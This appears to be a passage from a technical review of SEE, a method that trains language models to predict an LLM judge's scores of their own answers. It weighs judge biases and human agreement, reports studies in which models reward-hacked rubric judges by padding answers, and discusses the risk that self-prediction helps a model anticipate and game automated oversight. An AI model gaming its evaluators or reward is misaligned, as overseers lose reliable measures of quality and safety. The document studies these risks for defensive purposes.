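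The example also assumes that the stronger model succeeds where the small one fails. If the stronger model also scored 3 on 10 of the 32 weak questions that the "usually correct" model sends it, the developer would lose $1.50 of value, turning the net gain of $1.20 into a loss of $0.30. The developer can't foresee this from a self-predicted score, because it contains no information about the stronger model.

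### Predicting before or after the answer

In the routing example, predicting the score before answering, as Ashley and colleagues' models do, would save 1 cent on each of the 40 questions passed on, or 40 cents. Seeing the answer first would be worth more, 45 cents, if it let the model pass on three more weak answers in place of three good ones. But if the small model wrote long chains of reasoning and cost 6 cents per question, predicting first would save $2.40. Predicting first also spares the user the wait for a draft they won't be shown.

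A score predicted before the answer is written can't help choose among drafts, because it depends only on the question, which is the same for every draft. It also can't detect a mistake that the model makes only some of the time.

Ashley and colleagues describe two ways to improve early predictions, and both have drawbacks in use. A report card adds text for the model to read with every question, and accuracy fell when they shortened it. Fine-tuning for prediction means either storing a second set of weights or accepting worse answers. Ashley and colleagues also tested only single questions, and in a conversation a later question may need a stronger model than the first one did.

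### Turning digit probabilities into a score

The simplest way to read a predicted score is to take the digit with the highest probability. Ye and Ng instead multiply each digit by its probability and add the results, which gives an average such as 6.4.

The average can separate drafts that the likeliest digit leaves tied:

| | Probabilities for helpfulness | Likeliest digit | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
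| Draft A | 6: 10%, 7: 50%, 8: 40% | 7 | 7.3 |
| Draft B | 3: 30%, 6: 20%, 7: 50% | 7 | 5.6 |

Ties are a practical problem, as Landesberg found with GPT-5's scores.

The average is also the right number to compare with a threshold based on costs. In the routing example, suppose an answer has a 55% chance of scoring 3 and a 45% chance of scoring 8. If the system used the most likely digit, 3, it would pass the question to the stronger model, which would cost 9 cents and add only 2.75 points on average, worth about 8 cents. With the average, 5.25, it would correctly keep the answer. A developer who mainly wants to avoid terrible answers could instead add up the probabilities of the lowest digits.

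SEE's distillation phase suits averaging because it trains the probabilities from which the average is computed. Its reinforcement learning phase rewards only the digit the model writes, which may push most of the probability onto one digit, in which case the average would add little. The model also writes its five scores in sequence, so an 8 for helpfulness probably makes an 8 for correctness more likely. When ranking drafts, a developer should leave out the complexity and verbosity scores, as SEE's quality reward does.

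Damani and colleagues tried another kind of average with the RLCR model, which states its confidence in words. They had it write several analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidences. This lowered the Brier score only modestly because the confidences were already similar. Each extra analysis also takes time to write.

SEE's top-five accuracy is weak evidence of whether any of these readouts will work, because the judge's digit can be among the model's five most likely and still have almost no probability. Suppose the model gives 90% to an 8 and 2.5% each to 7, 6, 5 and 4, and the judge gives a 4. This counts as a hit, but the most likely digit is 8 and the average is 7.75. A user relying on either would accept a poor answer. Two drafts can also have the same five digits in the same order, and then a hit on both gives no reason to prefer one. A miss is more informative,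 because the model must have ranked at least five other digits above the judge's.

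## Whether predicting a judge amounts to knowing quality

A predicted score is only as useful as the judge's score it predicts. In SEE, only language models scored the trained models' answers. Zhang and colleagues say their results measure transfer between judges, not agreement with human preferences, and that they may inherit the judges' biases.

Human judgment entered the training indirectly, through the human-rated anchors in GPT-5.4's prompt, but the reward favors matching GPT-5.4's scores even when they are wrong. Suppose GPT-5.4 had missed the base model's error about the AK-47 and scored the answer 8 for both helpfulness and correctness. A model that recognized the error and predicted 2 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness would have received 0.15 less reward than a model that predicted 8 for both.

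### How often judges agree with people

The 2023 finding that strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time is dated, since both the judges and the answers came from much older models. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five later judges on the same benchmark, prompting them in several ways. The best combination of judge and prompting method matched the human verdict in 71.0% of 400 comparisons. This figure is hard to compare directly with the earlier one because Soumik counted a tie as a third possible verdict, which makes a match less likely.

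A figure like 71% means little without knowing how often people agree with each other, as *PromptOps* (2026) points out. Two studies that measured both found judges close to the human level:

- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether replies broke a given rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.
- *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human annotators on 1,994 items. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. People had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other, GPT-4.5 reached 0.806, and 27 of the 54 judges made the top tier.

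*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains.

Judges' agreement with people looks weaker on expert work. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had three experts rate each of 100 samples. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts' majority preference 50.0% of the time, for a kappa of 0.08. A majority vote of three judges agreed 69.2% of the time, with a margin of error of about nine points. Agreement was 78–84% on whether an output met the stated requirements but 50–66% on whether its execution was clear. A judge that agrees with people on one task therefore may not agree with them on another, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.4 agrees with people when it uses SEE's scoring guide.

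A judge can be consistent without being a good measure of quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. A model could learn to predict such judges' scores very accurately while learning little about what people value.

For self-prediction, the kind of disagreement matters as much as the amount. Random errors in GPT-5.4's scores mostly average out over training, but if GPT-5.4 always adds a point for bullet lists, the model can learn to add that point too.

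### Biases that a prediction can inherit

Soumik measured consistent biases like this one with pairs of replies that deserved a tie. In one set, the replies had the same content, but one used markdown, which produces headings, bullets and bold text. In another, one reply was nearly three times as long as the other but no better. Each score in the table is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer reply minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

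| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make a reply easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the formatted pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The sample is small, but those four judges chose markdown more often than the people did by at least 17 percentage points.

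Judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favored markdown. If SEE's judges share this preference, a model that learned it from GPT-5.4 would still agree with Claude and Gemini. A learned preference for length would be easier to detect, because Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers. However, these judges were older models choosing between two answers, while SEE's judges score one answer at a time. GPT-4o's low scores are mildly reassuring about GPT-5.4, a model from the same company, but Soumik did not test GPT-5.4.

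A hypothetical example shows how SEE's agreement score treats a model that has learned a judge's bias. The judge adds two points for formatting, but people do not. Model A predicts the judge's scores, while Model B predicts the scores people would give.

| Draft | People | Judge | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct, formatted | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong, plain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
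| Wrong, formatted | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Model A has a perfect agreement score of 1.00, while Model B scores 0.80. SEE's training would therefore make Model B more like Model A. A second judge with the same tendency would also rank Model A first.

Some judges also favor their own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave their own answers higher scores. Older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores. Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A detailed rubric may not prevent this, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites recent work that found same-family preference in rubric-based evaluation.

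None of the judges in SEE scores answers from its own model family, so SEE avoids the most direct form of the problem. But if a developer used SEE to train a model on scores from a larger model in the same family, the trained model would learn to predict the larger model's inflated scores for its answers, and its self-assessments would be too generous by any outside standard.

Agreement between judges is still some evidence of quality. In *UDA*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to move ten judges' ratings towards their consensus. On 100 new prompts with human preference labels, this raised the average correlation between the judges' ratings and human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. Much of the difference between the judges' ratings and the human rankings must therefore have been particular to each judge. A self-prediction that holds for several judges probably avoids some of these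 individual quirks, but not the biases the judges share.

Researchers would not need to recruit anyone to check whether a model has inherited its judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge and studies how training exploits them. The same approach would work for predictions. Suppose a judge added two points to every answer containing a list. If the trained model's predictions for those answers also rose by two points, the model would have learned the bias.

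### When training pushes answers towards a judge's preferences

During reinforcement learning, a model can raise its scores by writing better answers or by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. To tell these apart, they need a measure of quality that wasn't used in training.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 training steps, the model also answered HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with criteria written by physicians. Those answers were graded by GPT-4o-mini and by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also one of SEE's held-out judges.

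Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's grades rose together at first. Claude's grade peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, it had fallen to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's had risen to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, Claude's grade fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

A judge that is always too harsh or too lenient cannot cause this pattern, because that would move the whole curve up or down without bending it. The researchers acknowledge that Claude's errors could have changed as the answers changed. They found signs of template-like shortcuts both in the criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited and in how the answers had changed. Removing a random half of the criteria from the reward at each step reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points.

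Perfect self-prediction would not have exposed the problem. At step 600, the model would have predicted GPT-4o-mini's 72% exactly, and its agreement score would have been excellent even though a stronger judge gave the same answers 28%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the scoring criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT OSS 120B as judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results. Its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as those experts agree with each other.

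At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, this share grew from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT OSS 120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore prevented most of the false credit.

Even with the better judge, training produced answers that met the criteria but that the panel liked less when it judged without them. For the medical model trained with GPT OSS 120B, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the criteria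 was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the model could gain by adding material even when some of it was wrong.

This result is relevant to SEE because all three of its judges presumably used the same scoring guide. If the guide omits something that people care about, adding more judges with the same guide will not reveal the omission.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign in the trained model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the criteria. This gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score stopped rising. The score from GPT-4o-mini never gave such a signal. A model's probabilities can therefore contain information about its progress that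 its training judge's scores lack, and training the model to predict those scores might not reveal that information.

Judges that did not supply a model's reward can also misjudge its answers. In one experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, such judges gave a trained model high scores even though its answers did not do what users had asked.

SEE's results look different from those of the models that exploited their judges. The held-out judges' quality scores rose too, and the trained models also did better in direct comparisons, which don't use the five attributes. On the three public benchmarks, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained Qwen model's answers, and Claude and Gemini preferred the trained Llama model's, with win rates from 0.55 to 0.70. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, removing the criteria reversed the judges' preference.

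SEE also optimizes its answers less heavily. It runs 150 steps of reinforcement learning, while Claude's grade in the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues peaked around step 240, although the amount of data per step can differ between studies. SEE's training judge, GPT-5.4, is strong enough that Mahmoud and colleagues used it as a reference. A longer run or a weaker judge would make answers that the judge overrates more likely, as would choosing the best of many drafts by predicted score.

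### Openness and oversight

Predicting its own scores accurately could make a model more open about weak answers. SEE's reward encourages this openness. The base model's wrong answer about the AK-47 would have earned 0.40 with its confident prediction, but 0.59 with an accurate prediction of the judge's low scores. A user who saw that the trained model predicted a score of 5 for its flashcard advice would know to look for better help.

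The model also can't use its prediction to persuade the judge, because GPT-5.4 never sees it. This matters because learning to persuade a judge is different from learning to inform one. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read in full. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points when two copies of the model debated each other. When a single model argued without an opponent, becoming more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate.

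But the model is open only about faults that the judge notices. Reporting an error that GPT-5.4 misses would lower the model's reward, as the AK-47 example with the mistaken judge shows.

A model that can predict a judge's score may also be able to predict what an automated check will catch, because developers use judges to look for harmful or deceptive outputs as well as to grade helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could use SEE to help a model "anticipate automated oversight", which might help it game the evaluator, or could train a model with an evaluator that rewards harmful behavior. They left harmful datasets and generated outputs out of their code release, and they advise keeping independent oversight in sensitive uses.

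Being able to predict a judge's scores does not by itself give a model an incentive to game the judge. In SEE, that incentive could come only from the reinforcement learning phase, which rewards high scores, and ordinary training with a judge creates the same incentive without self-prediction. Self-prediction might make gaming the judge easier, but nobody has measured whether it does. None of the published SEE results shows a trained model gaming a judge, although Zhang and colleagues didn't design an experiment to look for it.

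The benefit to users is also untested so far. A test would need to show users the predicted scores and measure whether they catch more bad answers. A developer who wants the benefit with less of the risk could train the model on a judge that scores ordinary answer quality and keep the safety checks separate, with different criteria and with people reviewing some of the outputs. That would limit what the model could learn about the checks, though some of its skill might carry over to them.

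### A test with people

Human ratings could show how much SEE's self-prediction reflects answer quality. Researchers could take 200 requests and collect two answers to each from the untrained model and two from the trained one. Three people would score every answer on the same five attributes, producing 2,400 sets of scores. They would see the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, what scores it predicted or how any judge had scored them. They would also need time to look things up, or they could miss a confidently stated error as easily as a judge does.

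The researchers would then compare the average human scores with the model's predictions and with each of the three judges. Comparing each human rater with the average of the other two would show how much agreement is realistic. The most useful measure is the rank correlation among answers to the same request, as in a test between judges.

A model that had learned only to predict GPT-5.4's scores would probably still correlate with human ratings, because GPT-5.4's scores probably do. Even a strong correlation with people therefore wouldn't show whether the model had learned anything more about quality. To test this, the researchers could have GPT-5.4 score each answer several times, average the scores to remove random error, and compare answers with nearly the same average. If the model's predictions were higher for the answers in this group that people rated higher, its predictions would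 contain information about quality that GPT-5.4's scores do not. If its predictions were unrelated to the remaining differences in human ratings, the model would have learned nothing about quality beyond what GPT-5.4 can recognize.

A smaller addition would test for bias by having an editor rewrite some of the formatted answers as plain prose without changing what they say. If the human scores stayed about the same and the model's predictions dropped, the model would have learned to predict higher scores for formatting. The same test could be run for padding.

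Zhang and colleagues could begin with HelpSteer2's validation set, which contains replies that people have already scored on all five attributes. The trained and untrained models could each predict scores for those replies as if they had written them, and GPT-5.4 could score them without seeing the human ratings. The results would show, without any new raters, whether training on GPT-5.4's scores had moved the model's predictions closer to people's scores. They would not show how well a model can detect mistakes in its own replies, because other models wrote these ones.
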